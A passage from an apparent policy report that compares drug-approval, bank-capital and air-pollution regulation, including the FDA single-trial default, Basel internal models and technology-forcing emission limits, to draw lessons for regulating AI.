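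By the 2000s the lag had reversed. Downing et al. (2012) compared reviews of new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. The median total review took 322 days at the FDA and 366 days at its European counterpart. Of the 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% were approved first in the United States.

This result counts against the view that the 1962 standard was mainly to blame for the drug lag. The FDA still generally wanted two good trials in 2005, but it reviewed the results sooner. Even in the 1970s, some of the delay had come from particular offices. No new drug for high blood pressure won American approval between 1963 and 1973, according to Cato Institute's *Rx*, and new managers in the responsible division later helped end the delay. An understaffed regulator can hold up a better method for years under almost any style of rule.

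Fees were not the only cause of faster reviews, since the FDA also began approving some drugs on earlier evidence in the same year. Review times also leave out the harm that Peltzman cared about most. The count starts when a company applies, so it excludes the years spent on trials and the drugs that companies never developed because the trials would have cost too much.

### Animal testing

Animal testing is the clearest case in drug law of a method that stayed in place after alternatives appeared, but the statute contributed less to this than its critics often suggest.

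In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to test new drugs for safety by "all methods reasonably applicable". The law didn't specify a method, but in practice companies gave drugs to animals first. The 1962 law mentioned animal tests explicitly, allowing the FDA to demand reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before a company tried a drug on people.

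Wardell and Lasagna acknowledged that the tests stopped companies from giving people drugs after only skimpy animal work. The tests could also block useful drugs. Large American trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol stopped for a time because of a suspicion that these drugs caused tumours in one strain of mouse. Scientists abroad did not fully accept the reasoning, and patients there kept taking the drugs.

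The other danger was that safety tests could give false assurance. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered multiple organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody called TGN1412, even though monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher.

By then researchers were developing substitutes, including computer models and "organ chips", small devices lined with living human cells. Emulate, a company that makes such chips, reported in 2022 that its liver chip had identified 87% of the liver-damaging drugs in a set of 27, with no false alarms. Most of the harmful drugs had passed animal testing. The set was small and the company was testing its own product, but this kind of evidence should let a new method compete with an old one.

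In December 2022 Congress replaced the 60-year-old phrase about animals with "nonclinical tests", and listed cell-based tests, organ chips and computer models alongside animal studies. The old wording had allowed the FDA to ask for animal tests but had never required it to, and the agency's regulations already accepted laboratory studies "in vitro", meaning outside a living body. Much of the lock-in came from habit. Reviewers knew how to read a rat study, and a company with a promising drug had little reason to risk a long delay by being the first to apply without one.

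Changing the statute therefore did not settle what the FDA would accept. In April 2025 the agency published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, proteins designed to attach to one specific target, often a human one that animals lack or have in a different form. In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on shortening or dropping long toxicity studies in monkeys for some antibodies.

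The FDA has justified the change by noting that over 90% of drugs that look safe and effective in animals never win approval. Passing animal tests is therefore weak evidence that a drug is safe and effective in people. But a replacement has to keep as many dangerous drugs away from people as animal tests did, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how many that was.

### Flexibility under the same law

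The FDA has loosened its requirements for human trials without Congress rewriting the 1962 definition. Accelerated approval, which began in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients but has not been shown to do so. The company must then run further trials to verify the benefit.

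The weak part of this bargain is the follow-up after approval. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Results from the follow-up trial, reported in 2019, showed that the drug did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given the FDA power to require that a follow-up trial be under way before approval. An AI regulator that let developers release a model on provisional evidence would need a similar power and would have to use it much faster.

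Bayesian trials are a more technical example. A conventional analysis calculates how often a useless drug would produce results this good. A Bayesian analysis combines the results with earlier information, such as data from adults when the trial is in children, to calculate the probability that the drug works. The FDA issued guidance on these designs in January 2026. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, notes that the first approach the guidance offers for setting the success criterion is to calibrate the trial to the conventional error rate, and calls this discouraging at first glance. Any equivalence clause can have this problem, because a new method that must meet the old method's standard may lose the advantage that made it worth adopting.

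In February 2026, the FDA replaced the two-trial rule with a default of one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, while keeping the option of asking for two. Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

The FDA's adoption of a single-trial default was a smaller change than it sounded. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 did so with one pivotal trial. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) suggested that the agency's leaders were celebrating something it already did, and doubted that a surge in drug development would follow.

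FDA published the details in June in a draft with the same title as the 2019 one, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). FDA generally expects a company with a single trial to have either highly persuasive results or strong confirmatory evidence, such as good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The draft warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may let through too many useless drugs when there was little reason to expect them to work, as in the first row of the table above. It adds that two trials of different designs can be more convincing than two identical ones, because they are less likely to share a flaw.

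The draft is stricter than the 2019 version in one respect. The 2019 version treated some large trials as equivalent to two trials each. The FDA removed that passage, so a company with one trial must always supply confirmatory evidence as well.

None of this required a change in statute or regulation. The FDA's leaders announced the new default in a medical journal and followed it with nonbinding guidance. This process is fast but gives outsiders little say. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills accused the FDA of choosing its standards on political and personal whims. A later commissioner could restore the two-trial default just as easily.

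### Locking in a good method

The history of drug approval also contains the best argument for writing a method into law. British researchers had run a randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in the 1940s, but in 1962 American companies could still sell a drug based on testimonials and doctors' impressions, and many did. Once the FDA stopped accepting that kind of evidence, every company that wanted to sell a new drug had to learn to run controlled trials.

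In 1970, drug manufacturers complained to the FDA that retesting older drugs was impractical because there were not enough clinical investigators. The requirement gave companies and universities a reason to train more. Some spending that looks like diversion in the first years of a rule may build skills the industry should have had already. Some air pollution rules pushed technology forward in a similar way.

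Even Wardell and Lasagna conceded that new medicines no longer went untested and that every drug introduced since 1962 had some proof that it worked. Lasagna had supported controlled trials at the Senate hearings, so he objected to how the FDA applied the idea, not to the idea itself. The law's role in the spread of trials is less clear, because British doctors also adopted them under a regulator that demanded less proof of effectiveness.

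The controlled trial has lasted because the same comparison works whether the treatment is an antibiotic, a vaccine or a gene therapy that nobody had imagined in 1962. A virology quiz is not general in this way, and AI models outgrew such quizzes in about three years. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a comparison between people who attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and people who attempt it without. Such comparisons can be hard to do well, and Anthropic's laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

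### Bad drugs approved and good drugs delayed

A regulator can err by approving a new drug that doesn't work, or by rejecting or delaying one that does. Journalists can interview victims of the first mistake, but people who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it exists, so officials face more pressure to avoid the first mistake. Sometimes the harm from delay is obvious to everyone. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study that returns to the 1973 question, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

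*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one. It then calculated, for 25 of the deadliest diseases, what chance of approving a useless drug would minimise the total expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy in the analysis, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional 2.5%.

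Such a threshold would let through many useless drugs. If one candidate in ten works, as in the first row of the earlier table, about seven in ten of the drugs that passed a single trial at 25% would do nothing. A patient with months to live might reasonably accept those odds. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the same method gives a threshold of 1.2% to 1.5%, so the uniform 2.5% is too lenient for prostate cancer, though too strict for the deadlier cancer.

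## Bank capital: fixed risk weights, banks' own models and broad principles

In the 20 years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, bank regulators moved from a short list of fixed numbers to calculations that banks designed for themselves, and Britain's regulator also relied heavily on broad principles. These changes altered the style of rule itself, whereas Congress left the legal standard for drugs almost untouched while the FDA changed how it applied that standard. The banking rules all applied to the same industry and aimed to keep banks sound, so they allow a closer comparison of styles than the rules for nuclear power or medicine do.

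### What bank capital is

A bank mostly lends out other people's money. Suppose it makes loans of 100 million, using 92 million from depositors and other lenders and 8 million from its shareholders. The 8 million is its capital. The bank has lent this out along with the rest, so it isn't cash sitting in a vault. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. A loss of 10 million would use up the shareholders' 8 million and leave the bank 2 million short of what it owes.

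Shareholders often prefer to put in less capital, because if 4 million supports the same loans, a similar profit gives them nearly twice the return. Lenders to an ordinary company would charge more if it had so little capital, but bank depositors are insured and a big bank's other lenders tend to expect a government rescue. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

By the 1980s, big international banks were running down their capital, and countries that demanded more of it put their own banks at a disadvantage. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, agreed on a common minimum in July 1988. The agreement had no legal force, so each country had to write it into its own rules.

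### The 1988 accord

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gave every kind of asset one of five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and had to hold capital of at least 8% of the total by the end of 1992. For a single loan:

capital = loan × weight × 8%

| 100 million lent to | Weight | Capital needed |
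|---|---|---|
| A company | 100% | 8 million |
| Households, as home mortgages | 50% | 4 million |
| A bank in a rich country | 20% | 1.6 million |

A "rich country" meant a member of the OECD, a group of mostly industrial economies, or a country with a special lending arrangement with the International Monetary Fund. The weight for a private company was the same however sound the company was, so even a loan to Germany's strongest manufacturer needed five times as much capital as a loan to a weak German bank.

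The committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to use them as a guide to pricing. It also said that the framework mainly addressed the risk that borrowers would fail to pay, and left supervisors to consider other risks. In this report's terms, the accord was prescriptive about measurement. Banks could lend to whomever they liked, but they had to measure the risk by the committee's method, even if they had a better one.

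### How banks worked around the weights

Banks soon reshaped their lending to fit the weights, as car makers tuned engines to a fixed emissions test. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the form of a business to reduce a requirement while keeping most of the risk. In a working paper written for the committee about the accord's effects, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues examined two forms of it: moving to riskier assets within the same weight class, and restructuring assets so that they needed less capital.

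An invented example shows why a bank would pick riskier borrowers when safe and risky loans require the same capital. A bank can lend 100 million to a safe company or a weaker one, and either loan requires 8 million of capital. The safe company pays 1 million a year above the cost of funds, and losses on such loans average 0.1 million a year, so the bank earns 0.9 million, a return on capital of about 11%. The weaker company pays 3 million, with average losses of 1.5 million, so the bank earns 1.5 million, a return of about 19%, and prefers that loan. If the rule required 4 million of capital for the safe loan and 12 million for the risky one, the returns would be 22.5% and 12.5%, and the bank would prefer the safe company.

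Turning loans into securities was more elaborate:

1. A bank has 100 million of company loans, which need 8 million of capital. It expects to lose about 1 million on them.
2. It sells the loans to a separate company created for the purpose, which raises the money by issuing securities backed by the loans.
3. The securities come in two slices. A junior slice of 5 million absorbs the first losses, and a senior slice of 95 million loses money only if total losses exceed 5 million.
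4. Outside investors buy the senior slice, and the bank keeps the junior one.

The bank still bears the first 5 million of losses, which covers nearly all the likely losses. Even a strict regulator who demanded capital equal to the whole junior slice would now ask for 5 million instead of 8 million. David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist who had contributed to the committee's working paper, analysed such techniques in a 2000 article, *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord*. He also saw some benefit in them where the fixed weight was far too high for the real risk, because without arbitrage a bank might have stopped lending to its soundest customers.

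Banks could also reduce their required capital by swapping mortgages for securities. From 2002, American rules gave the highest-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%. A bank that swapped 100 million of home mortgages for top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages could cut its required capital from 4 million to 1.6 million. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) cites the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low weights made these securities so attractive that they became important to the whole financial system.

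The ratings proved unreliable. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. Many of the senior slices eventually repaid most of what they owed, but their market prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, when banks that held very little capital against them were least able to absorb losses. Because of the low risk weight, banks and regulators had thought the securities were safer than they were.

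This is only partly a case of an outdated rule. The single weight for all companies was crude when the committee adopted it, and the committee said so. The weight for top-rated mortgage securities was only about five years old when the crisis began. It came from an update meant to take account of modern finance, and that update made things worse.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

The committee agreed on a replacement, Basel II, in June 2004, and German banks began using it in 2007, nearly two decades after the first accord. Under Basel II, according to GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, banks were supposed to develop increasingly sophisticated ways to measure risk while supervisors spot-checked the models. The rules would keep up with practice because each bank could improve its methods without waiting for a new accord. The committee had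 already allowed a similar approach for trading risk in 1996.

A bank could keep fixed weights or apply to use its own models. In the simpler version of the model-based approach, the bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and the committee's formula converted that estimate into a weight. Under the fixed approach, a bank needed 8 million of capital for an unsecured loan of 100 million to a German company without a credit rating. If it used the simpler model-based version and estimated the chance of default at 0.38%, the median in the German data, the formula gave a weight of 65% and the bank needed 5.2 million. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

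Supervisors approved a bank's model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and the bank had to validate it every year afterwards. But many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to examine them one at a time.

In a 2022 Journal of Finance study, Behn and colleagues tested how well capital requirements based on banks' own models worked. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use their own models, and these banks accounted for about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, the same bank reported default estimates for loans under both systems, but the estimates determined capital requirements only for loans under the new one.

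The researchers could then compare two banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. The estimates should have been roughly equal, because the chance of default depends on the company and not on the particular loan. But the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

The banks' default estimates for loans under the models were also too low. From 2008 to 2012, they averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the borrowers defaulted each year. For loans still under fixed weights, the same banks' estimates averaged 2.6%, and the actual default rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%.

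Underestimating a borrower's chance of default reduces the capital requirement most when the borrower looks safe, because the requirement rises steeply at low chances of default. The largest errors were among loans to these safe-looking borrowers. The table divides the loans covered by the models into four groups, each with the same number of loans.

| Chance of default the bank reported | Actual defaults compared with the reported rate | Capital per €100 unsecured, from reported rates | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
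|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual defaults, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital across all four groups, an increase of 76%. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks, which again suggests the incentive mattered.

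### Were the banks gaming the models?

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not noticeably lower their risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, which supervisors would probably have spotted. But when the researchers checked in 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.

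An honest bank could make the same error. If several banks assess a company, the one with the most optimistic model will offer the best terms and win the loan, so the register will record the most optimistic estimate. But banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans covered by the models and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that they knew the first group was riskier and that honest error is not the whole explanation. However, the researchers had to reconstruct these rates from repayment and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

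Another possible explanation, which would support opponents of prescriptive rules, is that the approval process was too rigid. Once supervisors had approved a model, the bank had to stick to it, and loan officers attracted attention if they overrode its estimates too often. Basel II might then have replaced one method fixed by the regulator with hundreds fixed by approval. Behn and colleagues checked this by comparing the simpler version with the advanced one, which gives banks more freedom. The advanced version produced lower risk weights and higher losses, so more freedom did not seem to help. But banks using the simpler version made less accurate default estimates in three of the five years, and the sample was too small to settle the question statistically, so rigid approval may have contributed.

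The study covers one country and five years that began with a recession, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation because loans under fixed weights showed no similar bias. The researchers did not calculate whether the reform did more harm than good. The banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% compared with the rest, and some of that credit was presumably useful. The reform also helped the largest banks grow at the expense of small ones that could not afford to build approved models.

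The bias in banks' estimates was smaller for the few companies with an outside credit rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that this was because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Similarly, AI developers that write their own safety frameworks might estimate their models' danger more reliably if an independent tester had published its own estimate.

### Under-reported trading risk

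Banks' estimates of trading risk are easier to check, because the losses show up within days. A bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank with a riskier portfolio reports a larger figure, but if all banks' estimates are accurate, their losses should exceed those estimates equally often.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, counted how often losses at large American, European and Canadian banks exceeded the banks' own risk estimates from 2002 to 2013. If the estimates were accurate, losses would exceed them on 1% of days, or an average of 0.63 days in a quarter with 63 trading days. The average over 497 quarterly observations was close to this, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in the calm years before 2007, 1.52 during the crisis and 0.15 afterwards.

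A crisis surprises every bank, so the study compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in a quarter. A large fall in a bank's capital (one standard deviation) preceded 1.17 extra bad days in the next quarter, about twice the usual number. Banks seem to have understated their risk when capital was scarce. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need reliable reports.

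The penalty for understating risk was weak. A bank had to hold capital equal to its ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier. The multiplier started at 3, rose if the bank's losses exceeded its daily value-at-risk on five or more days in a year, and reached 4 at ten days. If a bank understates its risk by 25% and gets the maximum multiplier, it holds 0.75 × 4 = 3 times its true value-at-risk, the same as an honest bank. Until its multiplier rises, it holds a quarter less. The deterrent was somewhat stronger than this because supervisors could also scrutinise the bank more closely.

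Some banks may have had bad models that happened to fail as their capital ran low. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the threshold where penalties start. A bank that has just crossed the threshold already faces extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another bad day. These banks had almost five times as many bad days in the next quarter as banks just below the threshold. A bank with a recent run of bad days might also have a worse model, but Begley and colleagues still found that weaker capital leads to more bad days when they controlled for earlier ones.

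### Northern Rock and principles-based supervision

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks until 2013. British banks had to follow the international capital rules, but beyond these the FSA favoured what it called "more principles-based regulation". It focused on outcomes. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* records the FSA's view that a firm's board and managers were primarily responsible for its soundness.

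Northern Rock became the best-known failure under this approach. It had grown into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term from other financial institutions instead of relying on customers' deposits, according to an American embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In August 2007 that lending dried up. Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency support, depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

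The FSA's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, describes what they found:

- Supervisors had held eight regular meetings with the bank in that time: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same months of 2007.
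- Until February 2007, the teams in charge of Northern Rock worked mainly on insurance companies. Three heads of department had responsibility for it in turn.
- It was the only "high impact" firm without a programme for reducing its risks.
- Supervisors did not have to give the FSA's risk panels any developed financial analysis, so the panels could not see how much its funding differed from other banks'.

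The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that one of those panels lengthened the gap between the bank's main reviews from two years to three about 18 months before the collapse. Parliament's Treasury Committee also concluded that the FSA had devoted too little time and too few resources to the bank, according to Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*.

The capital rules also did not address the risk that a bank would lose its funding. Capital absorbs losses on loans, but Northern Rock ran out of lenders before it had suffered large losses. A bank can satisfy any capital rule and still fail this way. In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's own models for calculating its capital requirement. Under the rules, the bank appeared to have more capital than it needed, and the next month it announced a higher dividend.

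The binding rules did not adequately cover the danger, and the supervisors who were supposed to deal with whatever the rules left out paid little attention. Northern Rock might have survived either fault alone. Basel III later required banks to hold enough liquid assets for a month of heavy withdrawals, and a fixed rule like that would have constrained Northern Rock even if its supervisors had never visited. Without such a rule, attentive supervisors could still have challenged the bank's funding, though they might not have succeeded. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reported that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

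The FSA's board blamed poor execution rather than the philosophy, which it kept. This conclusion suited the people who had chosen the philosophy, but outsiders partly agreed. In *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, Mayes and Wood concluded that the authorities had failed in practice, not that economic analysis had given them the wrong guidance. The FSA later accepted that the reports on Northern Rock and on RBS, a much larger bank that the government rescued in 2008, had shown major failures in both the international capital framework and its own supervision.

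Northern Rock had hardly any close supervision, so its failure is weak evidence against principles backed by such supervision, but strong evidence that a regulator can announce close supervision and not provide it. When a regulator neglects a firm in this way, a prescriptive rule at least keeps a written requirement in force, whereas a firm subject only to a principle can decide for itself what it means.

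### Floors, leverage ratios and the final Basel III rules

After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited what banks could gain from them. Basel III added a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores the risk weights. At the 3% minimum, a bank needs 3 million of capital for every 100 million of assets, however risky the borrowers are, and it cannot use its own models to lower that amount.

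The committee had rejected a simple ratio as its main measure in 1988 because it would discourage banks from holding safe assets. That objection is still sound, because a bank limited only by a leverage ratio has a reason to prefer riskier assets in everything it owns, just as it had a reason to prefer the weaker company in the earlier example. The leverage ratio works better alongside risk weights, because a trick that lowers a bank's risk weights doesn't change its leverage ratio.

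The package that the committee completed in 2017 also set minimum values for banks' default estimates, specified in more detail how to produce them, and withdrew some models. Its best-known part, the output floor, requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, whatever the bank's own models produce.

The German figures show roughly how much the floor can correct. If the standard weight is 100%, the floor requires 5.8 million of capital for 100 million of unsecured company loans. A bank with only the apparently safest loans would have to raise its capital from 1.9 million to 5.8 million, close to the 6.1 million that actual defaults would justify. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so it would not affect a bank with equal amounts in all four groups. That bank would need 6.5 million on its own estimates, which is above the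 floor, although actual defaults would justify 9.4 million. Because the floor limits extreme results but can leave a moderate bias across a mixed portfolio uncorrected, supervisors still have to check the models. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of them with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, wanted regulators to go further. In a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, he pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee using a simple rule of thumb, without knowing any physics, and argued that simple rules also work better in finance when the future is very uncertain. He reported that the plain leverage ratio had been better than risk-weighted ratios at distinguishing the large banks that failed in the crisis from those that survived.

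Behn and colleagues cite Haldane in support of simpler rules, and their results strengthen his argument. But a measure may predict well partly because few banks are trying to manipulate it, and most countries had no binding leverage ratio before the crisis. The United States had one, and many of its banks failed anyway. Haldane's argument is strongest where a regulator cannot check a complicated estimate. An AI regulator may well be in that position when given a developer's own calculation of catastrophic risk.

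Governments have been slow to implement the final package. The European Union began applying most of it in January 2025, with the output floor rising in stages, but postponed the new rules on trading risk. American regulators proposed a strict version in July 2023. In September 2024, after heavy opposition from banks, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a revision that would roughly halve the capital increase for the largest banks. Britain postponed its starting date to January 2027, more than nine years after the committee finished the rules.

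## Air pollution: rules that forced new technology and rules that froze it

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90% within five or six years, which nobody yet knew how to do. It is the best-known technology-forcing rule, a term Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, use for a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology. The Act sped up the search for better methods, contrary to what opponents of detailed AI rules would expect, although later air pollution rules give their view some support.

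### A limit that no car could meet

Carmakers had done little about pollution of their own accord. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that in 1961 they voluntarily fitted a simple device to cars sold in California, but did not actively try to develop others. They met the first legal limits, later in the 1960s, by adjusting the engine.

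The 1970 act required far more than adjustments could achieve. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that it was unclear at the time how anyone would meet the target, and that the act allowed any type of technology. The rule was therefore performance-based, with limits in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Original limit and deadline | What Congress settled on in 1977 |
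|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) | 0.41 grams per mile by 1975 | Same limit by 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile by 1975 | Same limit by 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile by 1976 | 1.0 gram per mile by 1981 |

The industry fought the law. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, and other executives warned that it "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Congress had included a "safety valve", described in Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, that let the head of EPA suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them. Between 1972 and 1975 the agency held hearings on whether to do so. It had trouble finding out what was possible, because a legal settlement in 1969 had forbidden the companies to share research on emission controls. EPA had to assess the technology itself.

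In 1973 regulators set interim limits for 1975 cars, which most manufacturers met with a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe. Its coating makes leftover fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen, producing mostly water and carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides are harder to remove because the converter has to take oxygen away from them. The three-way catalyst, which manufacturers introduced widely in 1981, handles all three pollutants at once. It works only if the engine keeps the mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range, so it needed electronic controls as well as new chemistry.

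Carmakers had resisted converters, preferring to modify their existing engines. Lee and colleagues credit the strict limits, especially the one for nitrogen oxides, with making carmakers abandon that approach. Because the law named no device, companies tried different solutions. Honda and Chrysler introduced cleaner-burning engines in 1975, while Ford and General Motors built converters of different designs. If Congress had instead written the best method of 1970 into law, it would probably have required engine adjustments.

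EPA estimated that the 90% cut added about $746 to the cost of a car. Later laws tightened the limits. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues) reports that new American vehicles now emit over 99% less pollution per mile than when standards began in 1967.

The act allowed a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that missed the limits, more than most new cars cost. The threat was almost too large to be credible, since few people can have expected the government to shut down General Motors. The safety valve made the threat more usable because it let EPA grant a delay and still impose interim limits that required new equipment.

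An airbag mandate from the same period had a very different result. The Department of Transportation issued it in 1969, but airbags did not become standard equipment until the 1990s. Gerard and Lave compare the two cases and argue that how an agency implements a technology-forcing rule strongly affects whether the technology spreads.

### Patents before and after the deadlines

To test whether the law caused the inventions, Lee and colleagues counted the US patents on car emission controls that firms successfully applied for from 1970 to 1998, and found 2,098. The yearly number rose sharply in the early 1970s and began falling in the middle of the decade. It then stayed below 50 until the late 1980s, when California and later Congress began tightening the limits again.

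They then compared each year's patents with EPA's estimates of what emission controls cost per car, which they used as a measure of how strict the rules were, and controlled for the overall number of car patents. Higher costs went with more patents in 1970–1973 and 1990–1993, the years around the two most demanding laws. The link was weakly negative in 1978–1981, after Congress had postponed the deadlines. The pattern held for both carmakers and their suppliers. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), the published version, also found that both groups innovated.

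The timing is more persuasive than the statistics. The researchers assumed that the cost of controls did not change between 1970 and 1972, so their estimate for the first period relies on very little variation. Patents are also a rough measure, since a trivial patent counts as much as the three-way catalyst. But it is probably not a coincidence that inventors lost interest just as the deadlines slipped and regained it just as new limits approached.

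Inventive activity stayed low for about a decade in between. Once manufacturers could meet the standard, they had little reason to do better. A numerical limit can force firms to develop new technology, but it stops doing so once they comply, unless someone tightens it.

### The sulphur rule that required scrubbers

EPA's first limit on sulphur dioxide from new power plants, in 1971, let companies burn coal that was naturally low in sulphur, wash some of the sulphur out before burning it, or install a scrubber, which usually passes the exhaust gas through a mixture of limestone and water that absorbs the sulphur dioxide. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) explains how the choice narrowed. In 1977 Congress told EPA to require a percentage reduction, and from 1979 new plants had to remove 70–90% of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise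 have produced. Washing coal removed less than 30%, so in practice every new coal plant needed a scrubber.

Two hypothetical plants show how odd this was. The first burns dirty coal that would produce 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide an hour, but its scrubber removes 90%, leaving one tonne. The second burns clean coal that produces one tonne an hour without treatment. Both plants pollute equally, but the second breaks the law because it doesn't remove any of its sulphur dioxide. The rule was prescriptive in effect, even though it set only a percentage and didn't specify a technology.

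The rule applied only to new or substantially modified plants, which gave power companies a reason to keep old, dirty ones running. It also ended most work on a rival method, cleaning coal before burning it. Patents for that method had grown rapidly in the early 1970s, fell steeply after 1979, and did not recover when a later law made cleaned coal useful again. This is the kind of lock-in that opponents of prescriptive AI rules fear, although the abandoned method could never remove much sulphur.

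Work on scrubbers themselves expanded rapidly. London power stations had used them since 1926, but only three commercial units were operating at American power plants in 1971. The number of American suppliers then grew from one to sixteen within the decade. Inventors rarely filed more than four relevant patents a year before the late 1960s, but filed at least 76 every year after 1970. Taylor and colleagues found that the timing of laws and of one serious attempt at a law explained 39% of the yearly variation in their larger set of patents, while public research spending explained 4%. The federal government had funded research on sulphur control since 1955, with little commercial result until regulation created customers.

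In 1990 Congress switched to emissions trading, capping total sulphur dioxide from power plants and issuing permits that companies could buy and sell. Popp (2003), in *Pollution control innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used patents and data from individual plants to compare the two systems. Inventions before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did little to increase the share of sulphur they removed, while inventions after 1990 did increase it.

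The incentives make this result plausible. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tonnes a year without a scrubber, and the law requires a 90% cut. A scrubber that removes 95% would prevent another 5,000 tonnes, but the owner would gain nothing from buying it. If permits trade at a hypothetical $200 a tonne, those 5,000 tonnes are worth $1 million a year to the owner.

Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the history does not support the claim that trading is better at producing new technology. By their figures, the best scrubbers already removed 95% of the sulphur in 1989, and most of the improvement in both performance and construction cost came before trading began. The cost of building a scrubber for a standard plant halved over about twenty years. Each time the industry's total experience doubled, the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising scrubbers fell by 17%.

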